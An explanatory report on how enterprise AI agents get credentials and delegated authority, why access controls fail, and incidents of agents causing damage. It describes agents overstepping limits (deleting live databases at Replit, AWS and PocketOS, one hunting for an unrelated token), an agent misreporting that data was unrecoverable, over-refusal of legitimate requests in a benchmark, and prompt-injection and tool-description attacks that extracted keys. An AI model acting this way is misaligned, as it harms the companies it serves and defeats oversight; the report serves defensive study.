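# AI agents in large organisations: access beyond what was authorised, and attacks on the systems around models

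## What is a company AI agent, and how does it get access?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions. The model is usually a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. Companies connect agents to email, customer records, source code and payment systems so that the agents can do office work as well as write about it. Each connection requires a credential, which is a password, key or digital pass that the other system accepts to grant access.

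An agent may use that access for something nobody approved, and attackers may break into the software that surrounds the model and holds many of the credentials. Both risks are easier to understand once you know who presents which credential to whom.

### From chatbot to agent

If an employee asks a chatbot about a refund, it can explain the company's policy or draft an email, but the employee has to open the payment system and send the money, whereas an agent can send it itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes a similar distinction. It describes generative AI as making content for people to use or act on, and agentic AI as connecting that ability to other software so that it can plan and act without a person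 stepping in each time.

On one official reading, an AI agent is a system that takes instructions, gathers further material as it goes and may then take some action. This reading comes from *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The project excludes systems, such as some chatbots, that only search documents and answer from them.

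*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force had adopted this draft by September 2026, but it is not yet a standard. In the loop, an ordinary program connects the model to tools, which are outside functions the program can call, such as "look up an order". The program sends the model the request, its standing instructions, a list of available tools and any results so far. The model's reply picks a tool, and the program calls it and sends the result back with everything else. This repeats until the model's output or the program's own rules end the job.

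The model only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call a harness, turns that text into action and needs credentials to do so. Kasselman and colleagues specify that the model must have no access to these credentials at all, so that it cannot be tricked into giving them away.

### Following one refund

Suppose a customer of an online shop receives a broken kettle, and a customer support employee types a request for a $60 refund into the shop's support application. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) lists the stages that such a request passes through in a typical company: person, application, agent, running program, tool and target resource (here, the payments database). The shop and its limits are invented, and the example assumes that the shop is careful.

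At each stage, some system must establish who is asking (authentication) and, separately, what they may do (authorisation). A staff badge, for example, can prove that someone works in the building without giving them the right to sign cheques.

The first step is authentication, in which the employee signs in with a password and a code from a phone. The shop's central login service checks both and gives the application a token, a digital pass that confirms who has signed in. The next step is authorisation, in which the application looks up the employee's role and finds that support staff may refund up to $200 per order.

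Next the employee delegates the job to the agent. Delegation means passing some of one's authority to another person, program or agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving the task its own token, tied to both the employee who started it and the agent program that will carry it out. The token can also record the task's purpose and limits, for example this order, up to $60, within the next ten minutes. An authorisation server, which issues tokens and decides what goes into them, checks the task token when the agent asks to exchange it for a narrower one.

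Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes this kind of token as authority on loan. The agent carries the person's authority for one narrow purpose, and the person can take it back. Dissanayaka points out a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the person consents once, at the start, and the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the person never imagined.

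Instead of lending the agent access, many people give it their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the institute's identity specialists, describes this as a common pattern that destroys accountability. The shop's records would show the employee doing everything the agent did.

An agent is defined by a set of instructions, a choice of model and a list of tools. It does nothing until a computer runs it, and the running program needs an identity too. Kasselman and colleagues treat the agent and the running program as one thing, while Bhushan wants every log to record them separately. The distinction matters when, for example, fifty copies of the same agent are running and one of them misbehaves.

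In a careful organisation, the identity system checks what the running program is and where it is running, then issues it a short-lived certificate. Other systems check the certificate whenever the program connects to them. A cruder method is to run the program under a service account, which belongs to software rather than to a person. Service accounts are not wrong in themselves, but Bhushan warns against generic ones, because the log then records the employee, agent and program under a single name.

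The program also runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. The sandbox blocks access to most things outright, without checking credentials. OpenAI cautions that a harness does not provide this isolation by itself, so someone has to set up the sandbox.

The program has to consult the model before it can continue with the refund. It first sends the request to an AI gateway, a step that Bhushan's chain leaves out. An AI gateway is a server that passes a company's requests to model providers and usually holds the keys for those providers. Microsoft (2026) describes one widely used gateway, LiteLLM, which issues its own "virtual keys". The program presents a virtual key, and the gateway checks it. The gateway then presents the shop's real key to the model provider, which checks that key and bills the shop.

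The real key is an API key, a long string of characters that one piece of software sends to another in place of a password. It is the weakest credential in the chain because it does not prove who is using it, as NIST explains, so anyone with a copy can call the service. It also generally gives access to the whole service rather than a single function, and it contains no reference to the employee or to a $60 limit.

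The model's first output is a request for the shop's refund policy. The program gets the policy from a retrieval system, which searches company documents and supplies the relevant passages to the model. The program presents a token, and the retrieval system checks which documents this employee may read. If the shop has skipped that check, the agent may read the board's minutes on behalf of an employee who isn't allowed to open them.

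The policy covers broken goods, so the model's next output selects the refund tool. The shop offers that tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP server is the program that provides such a connection. The agent program returns to the authorisation server and exchanges its task token for one that works only for refunds at the refund server. This follows the rule of least privilege, which gives every person or program only the access its task needs.

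The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the access section of the standard's July 2026 text, requires the program to send its token with every request. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it specifically for that MCP server. If the token is missing, invalid or out of date, the server returns error code 401. If the token is valid but does not cover the action, the server returns 403. For example, it would return 403 if the model's output called for deleting the customer's record but the token covered only refunds.

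When a server refuses a request with a 403 error, it can name the missing permission, and the agent can then request a token with wider permissions. Dissanayaka sees a gap here, because the token rules can establish that a wider permission is valid but not that the agent had a legitimate reason to request it. Asking a person to approve the request doesn't close the gap if they click "approve" out of habit.

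MCP's authorisation rules are strict, but authorisation itself is optional, so a server can follow the standard and check nothing. The rules about tokens apply only to servers that agents reach over the web. Under the standard, a server that runs as a local program beside the agent should instead take its credentials from the machine's settings. Knowing that a tool uses MCP therefore lets a company understand how the tool is connected, but very little about who may use it.

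Finally, the refund server connects to the payments database. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the token it has just received, so the server presents a separate credential of its own, which the payment system checks. If servers could pass tokens along, any server in the chain could reuse a token somewhere its owner never intended.

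The payment system then applies its own rules, and it is the best place for a hard limit. OpenAI advises companies to put controls, such as payment thresholds, as close as possible to the effect they limit. If the model gives the amount as $6,000 instead of $60, a cap in the payment system stops the transfer whatever went wrong earlier.

But the payment system has only authenticated the refund server. Unless the shop has arranged for the employee's identity and the task to travel with the request, the database cannot distinguish a refund the employee asked for from one the agent came up with. Bhushan considers this the hardest part of the design. Besides the agent's identity, a system needs a record of delegation, meaning why the agent may take this particular action now, and that record easily gets lost between systems. He proposes narrowing the agent's authority at every step. In the shop,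 it would shrink from $200 on any order, to $60 on one order, to a single call to the refund tool. Ordinary access rules often fail to keep it that narrow.

Once the money has moved, a workflow tool updates the accounts and emails the customer. A workflow tool is software that runs a set series of tasks across several systems, and it needs credentials for each system.

### Authority failure and containment failure

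In November 2026, Bhushan distinguished two ways an agent can exceed what people meant it to do. In an authority failure, the agent uses access it already has for something outside its task. In a containment failure, it defeats a security control to gain access it did not have.

Suppose the agent notices that the kettle customer also complained about two earlier orders, and refunds those as well. If its token covers refunds in general, the certificate is valid, the token is genuine and the amounts are below the cap, so every check succeeds. This is an authority failure, because the agent used access it had been given to issue refunds nobody asked for. It would be a containment failure if the agent found a flaw in its sandbox and used it to reach the payroll system.

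OpenAI gives a subtler example of the first kind. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody gave the agent the job of doing. An employee would probably recognise that this is a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover the case. The agent may infer that the renewal serves its task and go ahead.

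The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. A stronger sandbox would not prevent the two extra refunds, which call for a narrower refund token. But the distinction is less clear in some cases than Bhushan's definitions suggest. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to widen their access. An agent that finds an administrator's password in a file it is allowed to read, and then logs in with it, has broken no barrier but has gained access that nobody meant it to have. Whether this is a failure of authority or of containment depends on whether the password counts as something the agent already had.

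An outsider can also cause an authority failure. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The kettle customer's email might contain a line telling the agent to refund every order from the past year. The agent would then misuse its own valid access for the attacker's purpose.

### Attacks on the systems around the model

The second risk is an attack on the software around the model, whereas prompt injection works through the model itself. The gateway, the MCP server, the retrieval system and the workflow tool are ordinary server software and can have the usual faults, such as a login check that an intruder can get around or an administration page open to the whole internet. An attacker who takes over the shop's gateway can copy the key to the model provider and run up charges on the shop's account. One who takes over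 the refund server can use that server's own credential to send requests to the payment system, without involving any agent.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop these attacks, because they never reach the model. Microsoft says such systems appeal to attackers because they combine credentials, access to data, connections to models and the power to run programs. The shop's gateway and workflow tool also depend on packages from outside suppliers, and anyone who tampers with one of those packages can get inside every company that installs it.

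## Why do ordinary access rules fail to hold agents?

The shop in the refund example gave its agent its own identity, a token for one task and a separate credential for each system. Companies in a hurry skip much of that work. In the August 2026 NIST post on agents, identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo described the shortcuts they kept hearing about in conversations across the industry and in public comments on NIST's February 2026 concept paper. That paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The post is therefore a good guide to what goes wrong, though it has no figures on how often.

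### Four weak practices

An ordinary access rule names an account and lists what that account may do. The rule protects anything only while the account represents one known person or program, the credential stays with its owner, and the permissions roughly match what the job requires. The practices that Fisher and Galluzzo describe break these conditions.

The first is sharing credentials, as when an employee gives the agent a password or lets it use a browser that is already signed in. This muddles the records and weakens the tools that detect intruders. According to the *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) from the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards, rate limits and anomaly detection rely on each credential belonging to one actor with steady habits. When a person and an agent share an account, its activity has no steady pattern, so a thief using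 it is harder to spot. The foundation's members report private equity firms whose AI assistants sign in to email and document stores as partners of the firm, and insurers whose AI agents decide claims under a human adjuster's login. These reports don't include company names or counts.

Long-lived keys cause a different problem. Many tokens, like the API key in the refund example, work for whoever presents them. A developer who wants a quick demonstration puts such a credential in a settings file, and the agent then carries it between tools, networks and logs. A copy can leak from any of these places, and the longer the credential lasts, the longer that copy stays useful. NIST points out that companies often give short-lived agents credentials that far outlast them. Members of the OpenID Foundation have seen working systems that store four-month tokens for agents to use. Carelessness is only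 partly to blame, since in March 2026 most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key for direct access.

Overly broad access is another reason these rules fail. Administrators usually grant permissions by role, because listing every action a job needs takes too long, and people gain more as they change jobs. With agents, the excess access often dates from a trial. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes the usual course: a team grants wide permissions so that the pilot runs smoothly, the pilot turns into daily use, and nobody takes responsibility for reviewing the access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking. They also warn about systems that check permissions once, when the agent starts, and rely on that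 result for the rest of the run.

Most employees never use the extra access they have, because they have their own work to do and would have to explain themselves if they searched the payroll files. But an agent given a vague instruction may try several ways to reach its goal. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with broad access may use tools or data nobody expected, and may even delete whole datasets.

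The last practice is running an agent on an employee's own computer under that employee's account. The operating system generally treats a program the employee starts as if it were the employee, so the agent can open the same files and use the same saved logins. This combines shared credentials with broad access, and nobody has to make a conscious choice to share anything. The company also finds it hard to keep a central list of such agents. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that people will go on running agents locally because it is convenient. (They also warn against leaning too heavily on human approval.)

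### What one shared account does

Surplus access can build up quickly when employees share an agent. Suppose 60 employees use the same agent. Together they need 12 systems, but each employee needs only 3. If everyone had individual access, the company would have to grant 180 permissions, each giving one person access to one system (60 × 3).

Instead, the company runs the agent under one service account. Because the agent has to serve everybody, the account needs access to all 12 systems, and anyone who can type a request to the agent can reach all 12 through it. That makes 720 pairings of a person with a system (60 × 12), of which 540, or three in four, give the person access their job doesn't require.

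An administrator could easily miss the 540 extra routes because they appear on no access list. Each system's list has gained only one entry, for an account with an obvious business purpose. The number of extra routes also grows as the agent becomes more useful. If just one employee needs a thirteenth system, adding it to the shared account creates 60 new routes.

The model may refuse an improper request, but its judgement is the only thing that can stop each employee from reaching nine systems they have no reason to use.

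Giving the agent the rights of whoever is asking solves this when one person asks. The solution is less clear when an agent works for a group. The OpenID Foundation describes an agent serving a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. If the agent gets every right that any member has, the shared-account problem returns on a smaller scale. If it gets only the rights that all twelve share, it may be able to do very little. In the invented company, for example, two colleagues with different jobs might not have access to any of the same systems. Current authorisation frameworks have no standard way to express either choice.

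### When the agent finds its own route

Surplus access does no harm until something leads the agent to use it, and sometimes the task itself does. People usually give an agent a goal without specifying how to reach it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent meets its target in a way that defeats the target's purpose.

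In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the causes of such behaviour. It could point to a small domestic case, reported in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), in which an assistant asked to book gym classes booked them beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list.

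Access rules specify which actions an account may take, but not for what purpose. For example, an agent that maintains computers is allowed to change the update settings, whatever its reason for doing so. Such rules were usually good enough for conventional software, because a programmer had chosen the steps in advance and a reviewer could read the code and object. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so a reviewer who approves its permissions beforehand cannot inspect the steps it will take.

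### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse its access by doing exactly what someone asks, if that person lacks the rights the agent holds. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. About eleven years earlier, Tymshare had offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and they could name a file in which it should save its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics for Tymshare in a system directory, so administrators had given it permission to write there.

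Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to save the debugging notes under that name. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The customer had no right to touch that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, not the customer's. The compiler needed Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the notes. Hardy writes that it had "no way to keep them apart", and it could not indicate to the operating system which one to apply.

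Hardy also considered the obvious fixes. Making the compiler reject the billing file by name would leave every other sensitive file in the directory exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when an administrator gave the compiler an extra permission. To notice this, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

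*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an office example. An employee asks an agent to show everybody's salary. The employee cannot open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it does administrative work there. If the agent answers, it uses its own access rights when it should use the employee's. The shared account in the invented company creates 540 opportunities for this.

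Agents make Hardy's problem harder to trace. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe that the user who made the request, the agent that chose the action, the running program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be separate. Hardy's colleagues could have listed the places where the compiler wrote files, but nobody can list an agent's actions in advance because it puts them together from ordinary language as it goes.

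The agent might protect itself by checking whether the person is entitled to what they want. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested how well current models do this, using 100 office tasks with two versions each. With two exceptions, the agent started with the same request and information in both versions, and only a fact in the company's records differed, such as whether a new payee had passed verification. To pass, an agent had to finish the work in the version that allowed it and cause no violation in the version that didn't. Opening a protected record without authorisation counted as a violation, even if the agent then refused the request.

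The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the pairs. Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, but the two failed in opposite ways. Neon never made a forbidden payment or disclosure, but it opened protected records too early in 34.3% of the forbidden cases. Astra seldom did that, but it refused or delayed 31.8% of the legitimate requests.

Across all 11 configurations, premature reading made up 78.3% of the violations, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already gathered enough evidence. In a typical failure, an agent asked to pay an invoice fetches the payment policy and the payee's confidential bank details together, because both look relevant, and then learns from the policy that it should have checked the payee first.

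These scores do not estimate how often agents fail in real offices, because Zhao and Lin used trial runs to pick and toughen the tasks, and nothing in the test environment blocked an improper call. Their second experiment supports a firmer conclusion because they fixed its tasks before running the models. On the 12 tasks with protected records, four models passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of the pairs unaided. When the researchers added a short checklist of conditions to confirm, without revealing whether those conditions held, all four passed at least 97.2%. The models could apply a rule once somebody had pointed it out, but they often did not look for it before acting. A company that relies on such checklists has to know in advance which checks each kind of request needs. Zhao and Lin regard the model's judgement as one layer of defence alongside technical enforcement.

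### When outside text misdirects the agent

The person asking in the salary example had an account with the company, but prompt injection lets someone without one use the agent's permissions if their text reaches the agent.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it is misleading to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, as security specialists often do. In SQL injection, an older attack, somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can stop this with a type of query that keeps commands and data apart, so that the database never treats the contents of a form as a command. A language model receives the company's instructions and the document it is asked to summarise as one run of text, with no such separation,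 and predicts what should come next.

David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Developers can train models to prioritise the operator's instructions, or mark outside text as untrusted. Both make the attack less likely to succeed, but neither rules it out. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Like Hardy's compiler, it uses one party's authority for another's benefit. A programmer can repair the compiler, but David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

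Agents read a description of each tool to work out when and how to use it, and whoever runs the tool writes the description. A tool with a harmless name can behave well at first and change later. In demonstration attacks of this kind, which the OpenID Foundation cited in March 2026, researchers at Invariant Labs extracted configuration files and SSH keys, which give access to other computers, from two widely used programs, Claude Desktop and Cursor. No victims were reported. The attacks also show how the weak practices compound one another, because an agent can only give away keys that it can read. The same attacks would not have obtained these files if the agents had run in a sandbox without them.

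### How the person disappears from the chain

The refund example had one agent, but in larger systems one agent hands part of a task to a second, which may call a third at another company. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person to their personal agent, then to a specialised agent, and finally to an outside service. The last system in such a chain may see only that the request came from "Agent D".

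As with the refund server and the payments database, each system may verify only the system it deals with directly, so information about who the person is and what they are allowed to do can be lost at the first hand-over. Existing token formats represent a chain this long only awkwardly.

Suppose a support employee may read customer records but not change them. The employee's agent asks a records agent to "sort out" an address that looks wrong. The records agent works for several departments and can edit records. It confirms that the request comes from a colleague's agent and changes the address. The read-only limit was set on the employee's account, and the message to the records agent didn't include it.

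This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with an agent in the customer's role. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the same trick works on many processes that involve no AI. Agents built on language models are particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. The paper also describes a related problem, the orphaned instance, in which somebody shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it had delegated to keep running. That person can then no longer withdraw the authority they gave, and has also lost the record of giving it.

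Some common tools for building agents leave this problem to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined three popular toolkits (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and found that none of them limits what one agent passes to another by default. The MCP standard does better because it ties each token to one server, but it does not require permissions to shrink from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents. They ran a test only on LangGraph; they inspected the code of the other two toolkits and read the MCP specification. They acknowledge that none of the toolkits is presented as an access-control system.

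In their simulation, which had 8,100 possible actions, an attacker who controlled a helper agent with a shared, all-purpose token could take all 8,100. When the token covered only the helper's own task, the attacker could take an average of 1.5. The first figure follows from the set-up, because the shared token permits every action. The comparison is still useful because a shared token gives access to more as the company connects more systems, while a narrow token stays limited to its task.

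### New risks or inherited ones?

Most of these problems would have been familiar to a security engineer in the 1990s, and Tymshare's loss of its billing file did not involve a language model. Some writers conclude that agents do not pose a new problem. Cosgrove's opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (2026), argues that agents expose and accelerate weaknesses which companies already had, such as forgotten API keys and service accounts with too many permissions. Fisher and Galluzzo likewise say that many of the problems they describe have plagued identity management for decades.

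If the faults are old, many of the remedies already exist, and a company can start applying them without waiting for advances in AI research. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks.

Those who disagree mostly accept the list of faults but argue that the faults matter more than they used to. Lorica (2026) writes in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* that most of the weaknesses in recent intrusions were ordinary, such as accounts with too much access, and that the attackers' persistence was what had changed. The number in the title comes from an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by agents over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. Most of them led nowhere, but each failure set the agents back very little,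 and they kept going until they could combine enough small weaknesses to succeed. In another intrusion, AI did an estimated two weeks of human work in less than ten hours.

A forgotten account or an unlisted internal address used to be fairly safe, because finding it was seldom worth a person's time. Lorica advises companies to stop relying on obscurity or on an attacker's impatience, and the same reasoning applies to their own agents. Employees at the invented company might have gone years without thinking to try any of its 540 surplus routes, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task may well try one.

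The inheritance account explains agents' unpredictability less easily. A service account traditionally ran a known job, so a reviewer could check its permissions against that job. Two agents built on the same model can behave very differently if they have different instructions, and the OpenID Foundation says existing identity systems have no way to record that difference. Yet when NIST asked which threats were unique to agents, the foundation put credential sharing first and described it as a widespread practice rather than a novel exploit.

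The inheritance camp is right about the four weak practices, which all predate agents. Its case is weaker for prompt injection, which has no established fix to adopt if David C is right, and for agents that choose their own routes. A company that repaired all four practices could remove the 540 surplus routes, but its agent could still misuse the other 180.

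## What has gone wrong when companies gave agents access?

In six incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an AI tool caused trouble during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. In four of them, a coding agent reportedly deleted part of a live system. In the other two, an engineer exposed company data by following an agent's advice, and an email assistant summarised messages that customers had set it to skip. The causes, sometimes more than one per incident, were access that was too broad, a credential the agent could reach, a rule the product failed to enforce, and a person who acted on bad advice.

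These cases show how such failures happen but not how often. Most became public because a customer wrote about the loss or an employee talked to a reporter.

### Access that was too broad

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Customers describe the software they want in ordinary language, and the agent writes and runs the code. Lemkin had not realised that his app used a single database for both testing and real records. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the database's contents. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

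Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent could still write to the database, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at empty search results and run commands without permission. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. That error is a reason to distrust the agent's account of panicking too, since a model's explanation of an earlier action is only more generated text. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to hide what it had done, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have just lacked the right information.

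Nobody disputes that the product was at fault. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company separated test databases from live ones, improved its restore function and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Replit tells customers in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database and sees only a read-only copy. The agent's work can still affect the live database indirectly, because a table it deletes from the test database is also deleted from the live one when the customer publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer to approve them.

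Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost a live database while updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a small set-up mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates he wanted to delete. It erased the live system, including years of course data. Grigorev noticed while the deletion was under way, and later recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff.

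He blamed himself for letting the agent both write the changes and carry them out, which removed the checks that should have stopped it. Claude Code has settings that make it ask before it acts, but some programmers let it run with fewer interruptions to save time.

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about who or what was to blame in a third case. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, let its coding agent Kiro make changes. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a 13-hour interruption followed. According to Gizmodo's summary of their account, Kiro was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and chose to fix it by deleting the environment.

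In the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval for such changes, but in this case they did not.

In a published reply, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one service (a tool customers use to track their cloud spending) in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It traced the problem to a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".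 The company has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It did not explain in its reply how staff had noticed the fault.

The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. The insiders also mention the broad permissions, and Amazon's reply does not address whether Kiro chose the deletion. Amazon and the insiders mainly disagree about whether to call the permissions or Kiro's choice the cause.

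Kiro's activity log, its approval settings and the role's permissions at the time would help to decide whether this was user error. If the engineer saw a request to delete the environment and approved it, "user error" is a fair description. If Kiro didn't request approval, it chose a destructive step by itself and the permissions failed to stop it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but an engineer might never have considered deleting a live environment to fix a fault.

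The press and Amazon also disagree about AI's role in outages on its shopping website and app in March 2026. Nolan writes that internal documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. These reports are weaker evidence about agents' access, because an engineer can use AI to write a change and then deploy it themselves.

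### A credential left within reach

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live service. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted both the staging environment and the live service.

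The agent found that a credential did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that it searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting the volume. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

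Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Like the example of an agent that finds an administrator's password, this case falls between an authority failure and a containment failure. Written rules did not prevent the deletion. The agent later listed rules it said it had violated, including one against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Taken literally, that rule did not cover the deletion, because deleting storage through Railway does not use git, a program that tracks changes to code. The agent still described the deletion as a worse breach of the same principle.

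Crane blames Cursor and, even more, Railway. He says Railway's tokens all carried full authority and that nothing warned him of this when he created one. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that PocketOS had a token for its whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. The screens PocketOS saw when it created the token would show how much warning it had.

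Even the narrower tokens might not have been narrow enough. Abdelwahab describes limits on where a project token works. Such a token would have protected the live database if PocketOS had confined it to staging. But if the company needed to manage the live service's domains, a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete the database there. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Railway offered detailed permissions through OAuth, a standard way to grant an outside application limited access, but it had designed that option for other companies' apps.

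They also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and that one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. A usable copy did survive, because Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. But when Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and his customers had already had to manage without their records.

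Before the incident, Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but there was no such delay when a program sent the same command through its programming interface. Railway now applies the delay to both and also delays the deletion of backups. It promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

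### A rule that the product failed to enforce

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using an employee's emails and documents. In this incident it only found and summarised material, so it was closer to a search assistant than to an agent. However, companies use the same kind of rule to control agents' access to documents.

A company can put a sensitivity label such as "confidential" on an email. It can then set a data loss prevention policy, which restricts what software may do with sensitive material, to stop Copilot using labelled messages. On 21 January 2026 customers began reporting that Copilot was summarising such emails anyway, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that the fault affected Sent Items and Drafts.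 Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages can contain whole threads, including other people's emails.

Microsoft accepted that its product was at fault and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, but it may have started earlier.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a specialist whose own organisation was affected but who had not noticed the problem until a reader mentioned it. By then the fix had arrived. The specialist tested it with a labelled email about an invented project, and Copilot replied that it had found a message but could not disclose the contents.

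Microsoft says nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the affected folders hold messages the employee wrote. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) fairly objects that this misses the purpose of the labels. The companies had decided that Copilot should not process these messages at all, even for someone entitled to read them. The known harm is that Copilot processed them anyway, and there is no sign of a leak to outsiders.

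The incident may also help explain why most of the public cases involve deletions, even though agents in Zhao and Lin's office tests most often broke the rules by opening protected records too early. Employees will usually report a missing database, but a summary of a confidential email is easier to miss because it looks like any other helpful answer.

### A person who acted on bad advice

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report.

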